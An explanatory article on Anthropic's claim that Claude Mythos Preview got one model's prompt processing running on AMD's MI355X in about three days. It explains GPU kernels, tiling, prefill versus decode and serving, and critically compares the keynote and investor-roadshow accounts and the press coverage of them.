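# Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding to three days

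## What does it take to run a language model on a new chip?

In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had taken about three days, rather than the usual 6 to 12 months, to get a language model running well enough on a new kind of chip, AMD's MI355X. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that the result covers only one model and only prompt processing, the stage in which a model reads its input.

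Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users on 7 April 2026. It extended access to 150 more organisations on 2 June, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*. Newer models have followed. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Releases ‘Mythos-Class’ Claude 5, Triggering Tech Race* (2026) describes the first of them, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came out in June.

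Onboarding is all the software work a company has to do before its models run well enough on a new accelerator.

### Accelerators, kernels and one matrix multiplication

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), which were originally designed to draw images quickly; Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are accelerators with other designs. An ordinary processor has perhaps a few dozen cores that each handle complicated instructions well, while a GPU has thousands of much simpler arithmetic units that carry out the same operation on different numbers at the same time. This suits language models because most of the work of running one is matrix multiplication. In each layer of the model, the software multiplies large tables of learned numbers, called weights, by other tables that represent the text.

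A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. Running a model means launching a long sequence of kernels, many of them thousands of times a minute.

Sharpe, Singh and colleagues work at Modular, which sells software for running AI models. When the company moved its code to the MI355X, they used the multiplication of two matrices, each with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, as a test case (*Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on AMD MI355*, 2025). Each entry of the result comes from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second, and takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions. The result has 67 million entries, so the full calculation takes about 1.1 trillion operations. At the chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, 2.5 quadrillion operations a second, the arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond.

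The difficulty is getting the numbers to the arithmetic units. They are initially stored in the accelerator's main memory, a set of memory chips beside the processor. On the MI355X, this memory can deliver 8 terabytes a second. A naive kernel would fetch a row and a column from main memory for every entry in the result, without reusing any it had already fetched. It would move 2.2 terabytes in total, which would take more than a quarter of a second, about 600 times as long as the arithmetic.

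So kernels divide the result into square tiles of, say, 256 by 256 entries and give each tile to one group of arithmetic units. The group copies narrow slices of the matching rows and columns from main memory into a small, very fast memory on the chip. It multiplies the two slices, adds the products to a running total, and repeats this with the next pair until it reaches the end of the rows. Then it writes the finished tile back to main memory, once. Each number fetched is now used for 256 entries instead of one, so the traffic drops to about 9 gigabytes, which takes roughly a millisecond to move. Caches, which keep recently used data on the chip, can eliminate much of the remaining traffic, since neighbouring tiles need the same rows or columns.

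The best tile size depends on the chip. If each slice is 64 numbers deep, a pair of 16-bit slices takes up 64 kilobytes. According to Sharpe and colleagues, the fast local memory grew from 64 kilobytes on AMD's earlier chips to 160 on the MI355X. One pair would fill the memory on an older chip, so the arithmetic units would have to wait for the next pair or the programmer would have to store it elsewhere. The MI355X has room for two pairs, so the kernel can load one while it multiplies the other. A kernel written for the older chip would still give correct answers on the MI355X, though more slowly than the chip allows, but a kernel that needs 160 kilobytes will not run on the older chip.

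The choice of tile size also depends on the number of arithmetic groups, which AMD calls compute units. The MI355X has 256, so each handles exactly four of the example's 1,024 tiles. AMD's older MI300X has 304. It would also need four rounds, but almost two thirds of its units would be idle in the last one. A programmer would therefore pick a different tile size for the MI300X, and would then have to change the slices, the loading pattern and the use of local memory.

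### The MI355X and how it differs from Nvidia's GPUs

AMD launched the MI355X on 12 June 2025 as part of its Instinct MI350 series of data-centre GPUs. AMD's specifications give it 288 gigabytes of HBM3E, a stacked type of main memory, and a power draw of 1,400 watts. According to Lockwood, the compute units sit on eight separate pieces of silicon, called chiplets, with 32 units on each. Every unit contains four matrix cores, which are circuits that only multiply small matrices. Several levels of storage sit between those cores and main memory. Wccftech lists 131 megabytes of registers across the whole chip, 40 megabytes of the local memory that holds the slices, 32 megabytes of second-level cache and a further cache of 256 megabytes. Levels closer to the matrix cores are faster, and a good kernel moves data through all of them without leaving the cores idle.

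Peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits lowers precision but also reduces memory use and speeds up arithmetic. By AMD's figures, the matrix cores reach 2.5 quadrillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, 5 quadrillion on 8-bit numbers and 10.1 quadrillion in the 6-bit and 4-bit formats, MXFP6 and MXFP4. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so in MXFP4 each block of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor that adjusts those values to the right range. Real kernels fall short of these theoretical peaks, by an amount that depends largely on the software.

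On paper the chip looks much like Nvidia's B200, which belongs to the generation of GPUs that Nvidia calls Blackwell. SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI355X* puts the memory bandwidth level with the B200's and the memory capacity above it, and Lockwood calls the low-precision performance comparable. None of that makes a B200 kernel usable on the MI355X. The differences that force a rewrite are further down:

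- Nvidia's GPUs run threads (parallel copies of a program) in groups of 32, while the MI355X runs them in groups of 64. Fast kernels often have the threads of a group swap values directly, for instance to add up a row. Code that assumes 32 threads can return a wrong sum when there are 64.
- The instructions for the matrix cores are different, and so are the sizes of the small matrices they accept and the way each thread has to hold its share of the numbers.
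- Blackwell GPUs have a dedicated unit that copies whole tiles into local memory, and a separate memory for the running totals. The MI355X has no direct counterpart to either. Its kernels keep the totals in registers and issue the copies themselves, so the central loop of the program needs a different design.
- The second-level cache of the MI355X is in eight parts, one for each chiplet. Tiles that share rows should therefore go to the same chiplet, something a kernel for another GPU has no reason to arrange.
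- Nvidia's own 4-bit format, NVFP4, attaches a scaling factor to every 16 numbers, against 32 in MXFP4. Weights stored in one format need conversion before a kernel for the other can read them.

Even when moving between two AMD chips, Sharpe and colleagues had to account for larger matrix-core tiles, new instructions for converting between number formats, and a new kind of load that transposes a matrix as it moves into local memory.

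### CUDA and ROCm

Few programmers deal with all this directly, because a stack of software, mostly written by others, sits between the model and the chip. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, including libraries and tools. ROCm is AMD's largely open-source counterpart. The framework and the serving software at the top of the stack are mostly separate projects that work with both.

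| Layer | What it does | On Nvidia GPUs | On AMD GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Connects the operating system to the chip, reserves memory, starts kernels | Nvidia driver | amdgpu |
| Compiler | Translates a kernel's source code into the chip's own instructions | nvcc | HIP compiler |
| Maths libraries | Supply ready-made, tuned kernels for common operations | cuBLAS, cuDNN | hipBLASLt, AITER |
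| Communication library | Moves and combines data between chips | NCCL | RCCL |
| Framework | Turns a model written in Python into a sequence of kernel launches | PyTorch | PyTorch |
| Serving software | Collects users' requests, groups them and runs the model on them | vLLM, SGLang | vLLM, SGLang, ATOM |

The framework and the serving software look nearly the same on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and a model written in plain PyTorch will often start on an AMD GPU with few changes. Lower-level code is harder to move, and kernels that a company has written in CUDA for speed won't run directly on AMD GPUs. AMD's programming language, HIP, is deliberately close to CUDA, and AMD has a tool that translates much of the source code automatically. But the translation keeps the tile sizes and loop written for Nvidia's chips, so the result, if it runs, will usually be slow. The work of making these kernels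 fast again keeps many companies on Nvidia.

Some kernel languages also work on several makes of chip. The best known is Triton, in which the programmer describes what happens to a tile and leaves most of the details to the compiler. This is convenient but can make the kernel slower. AMD wrote the same attention operation for the MI355X in Triton and in its own language, FlyDSL, which gives the programmer finer control over the order of instructions. In the most demanding of the model's three types of layer, the Triton version took 0.87 milliseconds and the FlyDSL version took 0.53.

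### Prompt processing, decode and the key-value cache

Training produces a model's weights, and inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference with a language model has two stages.

In prompt processing, also called prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. All the tokens are already available, so the software can put them into one large table, with a row for each token, and pass the whole table through the model's layers. The model then predicts the first token of its answer. In the second stage, decode, the model produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each new token is input for the next step, so no step can start before the last one has finished.

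The key-value cache links the stages. In each layer, a part called attention gives each token information from the tokens before it. The model computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. It compares later tokens with the key to calculate how relevant the earlier token is to them, and the value holds the information they receive. Neither list changes once computed, so the software stores both instead of recomputing them for every new token. Prompt processing fills the cache with entries for the whole prompt. Each step of decode then reads from the cache and adds one more entry.

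The same layer can need different kernels in the two stages. A prompt of 8,192 tokens produces tables of the size in the example above, and large tiles work well. In decode, each user contributes one row per step, so a tile 256 rows high would be mostly empty unless very many users were waiting at once. AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark* (2026), on serving a family of large Chinese models on the MI355X, describes two sets of matrix-multiplication kernels for this reason, one for the many small problems of decode and one for the large, dense problems of prompt processing. Different factors also limit speed in each stage, so good performance in one is little evidence of good performance in the other.

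### The steps of onboarding

Teams work in roughly this order: they start the machine and its drivers, get each operation to run, check its output against a trusted version's, tune for speed, spread the model over several chips, connect it to the serving system, and test it under load. In practice they go back and forth between these steps, because every change made for speed requires checking the output again.

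Starting the machine is sometimes easy. When Sharpe and colleagues first logged in to their MI355X machines on 1 September 2025, AMD's monitoring tool listed the GPUs, and their own software served a model the same day. But later that week they lost time to misconfigured hardware and to missing components in Kubernetes, the system that assigns programs to machines in a cluster. The driver, compiler and libraries must all be versions that work together, and on a new chip those versions may be only weeks old.

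Every operation in the model needs a kernel that works on the new chip. The libraries provide kernels for standard operations, so most of the work goes into the unusual ones, and recent models have many of those. AMD's engineers faced this when they prepared the MI355X for training DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. (Training needs additional kernels to compute how the weights should change, but the forward pass through the model has much in common with inference.) The model uses three types of attention in different layers. With a text of a million tokens, each token reads about 7,900 entries of the key-value cache in one type of layer and only 640 in another, where the model has to select the entries first. No standard attention kernel does this. Modular's work was much easier because its software keeps nearly everything that depends on the chip in a few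 kernels, and only those for operations like matrix multiplication needed changing.

At this point the model produces output, but it may be wrong. A faulty kernel rarely crashes. More often it returns plausible numbers, and the model gets slightly worse or fails only on long prompts. The usual safeguard is to compare each operation with a slow, simple version that engineers trust. AMD kept a plain PyTorch path for its attention kernels for this purpose. The two versions never match to the last digit, because computers round after each addition and a different tile size changes the order of the additions. Engineers have to decide how large a difference is harmless, then test whether the complete model still answers as well as before. The trusted version can be wrong too. AMD warns that several published diagrams of DeepSeek's model place one normalisation step before an operation it should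 follow, and code based on such a diagram could run without any error message.

The next step is tuning. Sharpe and colleagues began with a matrix-multiplication kernel that reached 1.20 quadrillion operations a second on the 8,192-square test, against 1.56 for AMD's own library. They raised it to 1.61 in a few hours, mostly by adjusting tile sizes and similar settings. But this was for only one matrix size, and a model uses dozens. The engineers spent most of their first week getting the same result for the other sizes and working out rules for choosing the right settings for each.

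The other large gain in tuning comes from fusion, which combines several small operations in one kernel. For example, a common step that rescales the numbers in a row consists of eight operations: convert the format, square, average, add a small constant, take the inverse square root, multiply, convert back, and multiply by a weight. If each is a separate kernel, the data travel to main memory and back eight times, with almost no arithmetic done on each trip. A fused kernel reads and writes them only once. AMD reports that a dozen or so such fusions, each with a modest effect alone, together nearly doubled training speed and freed 22 gigabytes of memory.

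Many models are too big for one chip. The Kimi models have about a trillion weights, which take up some 500 gigabytes at four bits each, so AMD split each model across four MI355Xs. Each chip computes only part of every layer's result, and the chips have to add their parts together before the next layer can start. AMD's engineers use a method with one round of messages when few requests are running. Above 32 requests on four chips, or above 16 on eight, they use a method that takes two rounds but sends less data. Eight MI355Xs in one machine connect directly to one another, as SemiAnalysis describes, whereas Nvidia's large systems send the traffic through switches, so a communication pattern tuned for one arrangement can work poorly on the other.

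Connecting the model to the serving system means configuring which kernel the system uses in each situation and the order in which it handles requests. New prompts arrive while the system is still generating answers for earlier users, and those answers stall if it processes each new prompt immediately. AMD set its serving software, ATOM, to hold new prompts briefly and process several together, which made the answers flow more evenly and added negligible waiting time.

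The last step is a test under load. In the benchmark that AMD used, each request had a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 1,024. As the number of simultaneous requests rose from 4 to 128, the speed for each user fell from 116.4 tokens a second to 19.2. A company that wants to sell the service also has to test whether the system stays up for weeks, whether memory slowly fills, and what happens when one chip fails, and those tests take time no matter how fast the code is written.

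Tuning usually takes longest. AMD says that most of the engineering on DeepSeek's model went into the kernel work between "it runs" and "it runs fast". At Modular, the first run took a day and tuning took most of the next two weeks. 李's *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, names three tasks that have traditionally needed large numbers of engineers: adapting the low-level operations, tuning them and verifying that the system is stable. How long tuning lasts depends mainly on when a company decides to stop, because there is nearly always another few per cent to gain. *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡*, a report on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网, 2026), says that Anthropic's three days were the time it took to reach a usable level of performance.

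## What did Anthropic say, and on what occasions?

Anthropic described the onboarding in public twice in 2026. At an AMD product launch in July, it told an anecdote about one engineer and a weekend. It then included a slide with a footnoted comparison in its presentation to investors in November.

### The July keynote

Advancing AI is AMD's yearly event for customers and developers. On 23 July 2026, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, launched Helios, a rack that joins 72 of AMD's next-generation GPUs, in her keynote in San Francisco. AMD and Anthropic had announced the day before that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of those GPUs, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026). Su brought Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, on stage and asked why Anthropic had chosen AMD now.

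Brown answered by praising Helios and describing a test on the older MI355X, according to a transcript of the keynote, *Advancing AI 2026* (2026). AMD had provided a rack, and Anthropic expected bringing it up to take a long time, as it usually does with new hardware. Brown said one engineer connected the rack to Claude, asked it to "bring up this machine" and left it running over the weekend. The resulting graph showed the performance of "our leading model" on the rack "just going up and up and up over the weekend". Brown called this a testament to AMD's open platform.

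Su then said that when she heard that an Anthropic engineer was working on the MI355X, she asked AMD's team whether they were helping. They replied that Anthropic didn't need help: "They got it all covered." Fierce Network reported that Anthropic declined an offer of help, which goes slightly further than Su's words.

Su's story is the only part of the July account that comes from outside Anthropic. It's decent evidence that AMD's engineers did not do the work, though Su heard it second-hand. It doesn't show how well the model ran, or that Claude started from scratch. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) point out in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open source. Claude could therefore have read and reused years of AMD's work without help from anyone at AMD.

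Two days later, Shan and colleagues gave a slightly different account, in which Brown personally used Claude over the weekend, with a command called "/goal", to bring up Anthropic's internal inference software on AMD hardware. On stage, Brown had credited an engineer and talked about a model's performance without specifying how much of the inference software was working.

### The November roadshow

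On 10 November 2026, Anthropic began its roadshow, the presentations a company's executives give to large investors before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic launches IPO roadshow with $64B fundraising goal* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a plan to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $64.35 billion at the top of the range. Anthropic had just reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $536 million.

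Brown repeated the AMD story in the investor presentation, this time naming the model. Brown said Mythos "got Claude running on AMD" in three days and needed "basically no human intervention", as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026).

The slide gave more detail, but the fullest press accounts of it are in Chinese, so the wording here has been translated into Chinese and back and may differ from Anthropic's English. According to 新浪网, Anthropic compared an onboarding time of about three days with the 6 to 12 months that the traditional approach takes, and said Claude had ported or written close to 100% of the kernels with little human intervention. A footnote limited the result to prompt processing for a single Anthropic model on the MI355X. International Business Times reports the same limits in English and puts the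 result at "a useful performance level".

The 新浪网 report also says the result does not cover training, the complete inference process or every kind of performance tuning. That may be the footnote's wording or the reporter's interpretation of it. Either way, a result for prompt processing alone excludes those things.

Another Chinese account, Sina's *Anthropic Claude仅用3天完成AI模型适配AMD GPU，英伟达CUDA护城河遇挑战* (2026), which comes from the technology site IT Home, describes the 6 to 12 months as the usual time to get inference working on a new platform. If the slide meant that, the two figures measure different jobs, because only the longer one includes decode.

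A roadshow is separate from the registration statement, the legal document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO S-1 quietly undermines Nvidia's AI chip dominance* (2026) reports that, according to the registration statement, Anthropic's work can run on AMD's chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs as well as on Nvidia's. That would be true however long the AMD work took. The slide need not be in the SEC's files. Rule 433 of the US securities rules treats a recorded roadshow as a "free writing prospectus", meaning sales material outside the formal prospectus, but a company selling shares for the first time doesn't have to file the recording if it makes a version available to everyone.

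### Do the two accounts describe the same work?

| | Keynote, 23 July | Roadshow, from 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Model that did the work | "Claude" | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Model that it got running | "our leading model" | One Anthropic model, unnamed |
| Part of inference | Unspecified | Prompt processing |
| Time | A weekend | About three days |
| Human role | One engineer set the task | "basically no human intervention" |
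| Result | A rising performance graph | A useful level of performance |
| Kernels | No mention | Claude ported or wrote nearly all |
| Usual effort | "a big effort" | 6 to 12 months |

The two accounts probably describe the same work. The chip is the same, the same executive told both stories, and a weekend from Friday evening to Monday morning is close enough to three days. Mythos Preview had a successor by June, so Anthropic would more likely have used, and advertised, the newer model if the work on the slide had dated from the autumn. Work from the spring or early summer would have been ready for Brown's anecdote in July. International Business Times also reports that Anthropic only began working with AMD's GPUs this year, which leaves little time for two separate first attempts.

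Some doubt remains, because Brown did not name the model that did the work in July and the roadshow accounts do not name the one it got running. The weekend could also have been only part of the three days, if the engineer set up the machine first. But unless Anthropic says otherwise, it seems safest to count the two accounts as one piece of evidence.

If both accounts describe the same work, each corrects an impression left by the other. Brown did not say until November that the rack handled only prompt processing, so anyone who heard him in July would have assumed it ran the whole model. In November he told investors there was "basically no human intervention", but in July he had described an engineer who connected the machine and decided what to ask for. That is still very little human work, and both descriptions can be true if they differ only on what counts as intervention.

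The rising graph is weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that Claude kept improving the software over many hours without getting stuck or breaking it, which is impressive. But Brown gave no units or end point, so the line could have climbed all weekend from 2% of the chip's peak speed to only 10%, leaving most of its capacity unused. The November phrase, "useful performance level", at least implies that Anthropic had some threshold in mind.

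### How the claim grew

IT Home's article of 11 November already omitted the footnote. It described the three days as the time Mythos Preview took to work out how to run another model on the MI355X. From this it concluded that Anthropic could now treat different makers' GPUs as more or less interchangeable. It also mentioned a view that Nvidia's software advantage no longer mattered, but said it was too early to dismiss CUDA.

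Later reports had the footnote but rarely put it in the headline. 新浪网's headline on 12 November described AI adapting itself to AMD graphics cards and doing half a year's work in three days. On the same day, International Business Times used "AMD Chip Switch" in its headline and described Claude as "running on AMD chips" in its first sentence, but noted in its second paragraph that the result was for one specific workload and not a complete migration. Four days later, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* (Downing, 2026) had a headline in which the model wrote almost all the kernels "autonomously" and the time fell from "up to 12 months". The limit to prompt processing for one model appears in the article's accompanying summary.

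By 19 November, 24/7 Wall St. was describing Anthropic's computing as "interchangeable across vendors". It cited the registration statement, which says Anthropic can run its work on several makes of chip. But a company that can use four kinds of chip may still find some of them slower, more expensive or unsuitable for certain jobs.

Most of the press led with the broad version of the claim, but journalists aren't solely to blame, because Anthropic had supplied both that version and the narrow one. Brown told investors that Mythos "got Claude running on AMD", in a sentence that didn't mention prompt processing. A viewer who missed the footnote would have come away with roughly what the headlines said. According to IT Home, the idea that GPUs are becoming interchangeable also came from the slide.

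### Who stood to gain

The audience in November was deciding whether to buy shares, and Brown was among the sellers. Deutscher reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders were offering about 23 million shares between them, worth some $250 million to each. The story also suited the company's pitch. Brown had told the July audience that software engineering is Claude's "bread and butter", and in the story Claude did a difficult piece of it alone. It could also reassure investors who worried about what Anthropic spends on chips, since a customer that can change suppliers in days has more bargaining power over prices.

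AMD had its own reasons to welcome the story. Shan and colleagues write that they once gave the company no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia, partly because its software was broken. AMD could hardly hope for a better answer to that criticism than a customer whose AI got the hardware working over a weekend without AMD's help.

As part of the July deal, AMD also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Fierce Network counts AMD's stake among the industry's circular financing arrangements, in which suppliers invest in the customers that buy their products. AMD was later one of seven suppliers that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Another was Nvidia, which had the most to lose if the claim were true in its broad form and was now about to own more of Anthropic. The shares opened at $111.50, well above the range in the roadshow,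 though the AMD slide can have been only a small part of the reason.

All this is a reason for caution about the claim, but Anthropic also had a legal reason to get it right. Section 12(a)(2) of the US Securities Act of 1933 applies to anyone who sells shares through a prospectus or spoken pitch that misstates a material fact (roughly, one that a reasonable investor would consider important) or misleads by leaving one out. Buyers can demand their money back, with interest, unless the seller proves that it did not know about the error and could not have discovered it with reasonable care.

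The risk of a lawsuit makes some parts of the claim more believable than others. Anthropic's own records would show how many days the work took, which chip it was on and who or what wrote the kernels. A false statement about any of these would be easy to expose in court, and whoever wrote the footnote seems to have considered that. "Useful" performance and "little" human intervention are far harder to disprove. A court might also decide that three days of work on one chip was not material to a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. The law would then offer buyers little protection even if the claim were wrong.

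The SEC does not check such claims before a listing. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, carries the standard notice that the commission has not passed judgment on the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus.

### What Anthropic did not publish

Anthropic released no code, speed measurements, token costs or logs to support the claim. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the work or tell which of several quite different achievements the slide describes.

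- Speed matters most. A figure in tokens per second, beside one for the same model on an Nvidia GPU, would show whether "useful" meant cheap enough to serve customers or only fast enough to be worth improving.
- The size of the model and its number format affect how hard the job was. A model that fits on one MI355X needs no code for communication between chips, and a 4-bit model needs kernels that a 16-bit one does not.
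- Three days could mean one agent working steadily or hundreds working in parallel. The second would use far more tokens and might also need many more GPUs for testing, so the saving in time would come at a much higher price.
- "Ported or written" covers both translating a kernel that already works on another chip and inventing one. Anthropic already runs its models on several makes of chip, so Claude may have had good examples to copy and trusted outputs to check against.
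- Logs would show when the three days began, how many attempts failed, and what the engineer did when something went wrong.
- Accuracy tests would show whether the model still answered as well as it did on other chips. A graph of speed would not reveal a faulty kernel.

It is also unclear what Anthropic did with the software afterwards. AMD's announcement of the July deal mentions Anthropic's "existing use" of MI355X GPUs, which could mean anything from answering customers' questions to running more tests on the rack AMD had provided.

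## How much of the job is prompt processing for one model?

The footnote on Anthropic's slide excludes decode, training and every other model. Prompt processing is still substantial work and includes most of the operations needed for the rest of the job, but it uses the chip very differently from decode.

### Operations per byte

Engineers compare the two stages by their arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program carries out for each byte it moves from main memory. Dividing a chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives the intensity needed to keep its arithmetic units busy. By AMD's figures, the MI355X can do about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and move 8 trillion bytes a second, so it needs about 625 operations per byte. Below that, the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data.

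An 8-bit weight takes up one byte. For each token, the chip does two operations with the weight: it multiplies it by a number and adds the product to a running total. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the chip can fetch the weight once and use it for all of them, so it does about 16,000 operations per byte fetched. When it produces one token for one user, it does only two operations per byte fetched.

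The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical model that uses all 100 billion of its 8-bit weights for every token. It assumes one MI355X running at its theoretical peak and leaves out attention.

| | Reading a prompt of 8,000 tokens | Producing one token for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fetched | 100 gigabytes | 100 gigabytes |
| Operations | 1,600 trillion | 0.2 trillion |
| Operations per byte | 16,000 | 2 |
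| Time for the arithmetic | 320 milliseconds | 0.04 milliseconds |
| Time to fetch the weights | 12.5 milliseconds | 12.5 milliseconds |

Arithmetic speed therefore limits prompt processing, and memory bandwidth limits decode. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed would process the prompt in half the time but would not generate the answer any faster.

Serving many users together makes decode more efficient, because the chip can fetch the weights once and produce a token for each user. It would take about 313 users to reach 625 operations per byte. Serving more users doesn't help with attention, because each user has a separate key-value cache that the chip has to read at every step. Model designers can reduce this problem by reusing cached numbers. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 64 parallel parts of the attention layer share one set, so the chip does more operations with each number it fetches.

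### Decode and the cache

A good prompt-processing kernel keeps the matrix cores supplied with work, while a good decode kernel reads weights and cache entries as fast as the memory allows. The software around the decode kernel also has to avoid even tiny delays. A service that gives each user 50 tokens a second has 20 milliseconds for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 43 layers, so each layer gets less than half a millisecond. A pause of 10 microseconds per layer would hardly matter when processing a long prompt, but it would slow decoding by about 2%.

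In *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Kazuya transcribes a talk by Jonathan Gray, who led Anthropic's inference work on Trainium. Normally, a result sent between Trainium chips went from the first chip's fast on-chip memory to its main memory, then to the second chip's main memory, and finally into that chip's fast memory. Gray called this route "terrible for latency" in decode. Anthropic's engineers replaced it with direct transfers between the chips' fast memories.

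Someone who has finished prompt processing already has a working version of nearly every operation in decode, so getting decode to run should be fairly easy. But making it fast probably takes about as much tuning as prompt processing did.

The software also has to manage the key-value cache. Shan and colleagues estimate that a prompt of 8,192 tokens produces about 290 megabytes of cache in DeepSeek-R1, a model that compresses its cache heavily. At that rate, a prompt of 140,000 tokens needs about 5 gigabytes, and a chip with 100 gigabytes free can hold the caches for only about 20 such prompts. The software must decide which caches to keep, which to move to slower storage and which to delete and recompute later.

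Little of that logic depends on the make of chip, so Anthropic could reuse most of what it has. But Zyphra, an AI company that tested inference on the MI355X, warns that open-source serving software suffers from corrupted caches and race conditions, which are errors that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order. Both problems are hard to detect or reproduce.

### Running the stages on separate machines

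Large services often give each stage its own machines, so that new prompts don't hold up answers already in progress. One machine processes the prompt and builds the cache, then sends the cache over the network to another machine, which generates the answer. The operator can then tune each group for its stage and choose its size. SemiAnalysis lists Anthropic among the companies that serve their models this way.

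Sending the cache can be quick. Shan and colleagues report a transfer speed of 341 gigabits a second between two MI355X machines. At that speed, DeepSeek-R1's 290 megabytes would take about 7 milliseconds. Coordinating the machines is harder. AMD's ATOMesh program chooses machines for each request, preferably ones that already hold part of the cache. It also has to check that machines are healthy and take them out of service without disrupting the rest. AMD's published benchmark instructions start ATOMesh with the health checks switched off, which is fine for a benchmark, but a service with paying customers would need them on.

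### Many chips, experts and short numbers

Three other difficulties affect prompt processing too, but the company has not described the model, so they may or may not have been part of Anthropic's three days.

Prompt processing and decode place different demands on communication between chips. A single link between two MI355Xs carries 153 gigabytes a second, about a fiftieth of what each chip's main memory delivers. Prompt processing sends large messages, which the software can often send while the chips do arithmetic. Decode sends small messages that the next step must wait for, so the delay before each message matters more. AMD's communication library provides the basic functions, and most of the remaining work is choosing how to divide the model and when to send each piece of data.

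Another is mixture-of-experts routing. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This saves arithmetic but makes the kernels harder to write, because each expert receives a different number of tokens. In AMD's work on the Kimi models, each token goes to 8 of 384 experts. If 128 users each wait for one token, the average expert receives fewer than three tokens, so the GPU does very little arithmetic for each byte of expert weights it fetches.

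Even with a prompt of 8,192 tokens, each expert processes only about 171. With 8-bit weights, that is about 340 operations per byte, well below the 625 at which arithmetic becomes the limit on this chip. The table's figure of 16,000 therefore applies only to models that use all their weights for every token. A service running Kimi would have to process about 15,000 prompt tokens together to reach 625 operations per byte for the experts' weights.

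Companies often spread the experts over many machines. Shan and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts in a layer. Eight chips would hold 32 each, while 64 chips would hold four each and have more memory left for caches. But in every such layer, tokens must travel to the chips that hold their experts, and the results must travel back. This is probably the hardest part of large-scale inference on AMD's chips. Shan and colleagues found that techniques which work separately often fail together. One combination had a bug, since fixed, that made DeepSeek-R1 score nearly zero on a test of school mathematics. With one of the techniques switched off, it scored over 95%.

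The last is low-precision arithmetic. A 4-bit kernel has to handle scaling factors as well as the numbers, and its mistakes can be hard to see. In June 2026, AMD's engineers corrected a 4-bit expert kernel that did not clear some memory before using it. The model wrote fluent text with wrong answers and scored zero on the mathematics test, but only when few requests were running. A related problem remained in July. With 64 simultaneous requests, the score fell to about 80%, against 94% at every other number that Shan and colleagues tested, so testing only at 32 and 128 would have missed it.

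### Other models, training and reliable service

Adapting a second model should take much less work than the first if the two have similar designs, since most kernels need only new sizes and settings. An unusual attention layer can undo that advantage. AMD's engineers had already combined several of the techniques above for DeepSeek-V4, but they still had to leave out one configuration of Kimi because of a memory fault.

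Training adds much more work. After running the model forwards, the software works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. The kernels for this backward pass are often slower. For the most demanding attention layer in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AMD's fastest backward kernel took nearly five times as long as the forward one. An algorithm called the optimiser then corrects the weights, using running averages from earlier steps. AMD estimated that these averages, the corrections and a higher-precision copy of the weights would take up 55% of the memory in use, seven times as much as the 16-bit weights.

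A large training run can also last for weeks on thousands of chips. A small numerical error that would hardly affect one answer can influence every later training step, and the run has to continue when chips fail. AMD's published results are for 16-bit training on four machines, so they don't test either problem at the scale of a leading lab. Prompt processing doesn't test the backward pass or the optimiser.

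Reliable service is difficult too, because some faults only appear with real users. InfoQ (2025) reports on Anthropic's review of several bugs that had made Claude's answers worse that summer. One was a hidden fault in the compiler for Google's TPUs, in an operation that helps pick the next token. It affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic already used TPUs in production and had what it called "strict equivalence standards" for different chips. A model that Claude had got running over a weekend would need at least as much checking.

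### What prompt processing is worth by itself

However, prompt processing runs the entire model. Every token passes through the matrix multiplications, attention, normalisation and, if the model has them, the experts. Claude had to supply a working kernel for each to get prompt processing running.

Software that only processes prompts can still write an answer, but slowly. For each new token, it predicts what follows the prompt, adds that token to the end, and processes the longer prompt from the beginning. With an 8,000-token prompt, the imaginary model in the table would need about a third of a second per new token, instead of 12.5 milliseconds. Brown's statement that Mythos "got Claude running on AMD" could therefore be literally true even if nobody had written a decode kernel.

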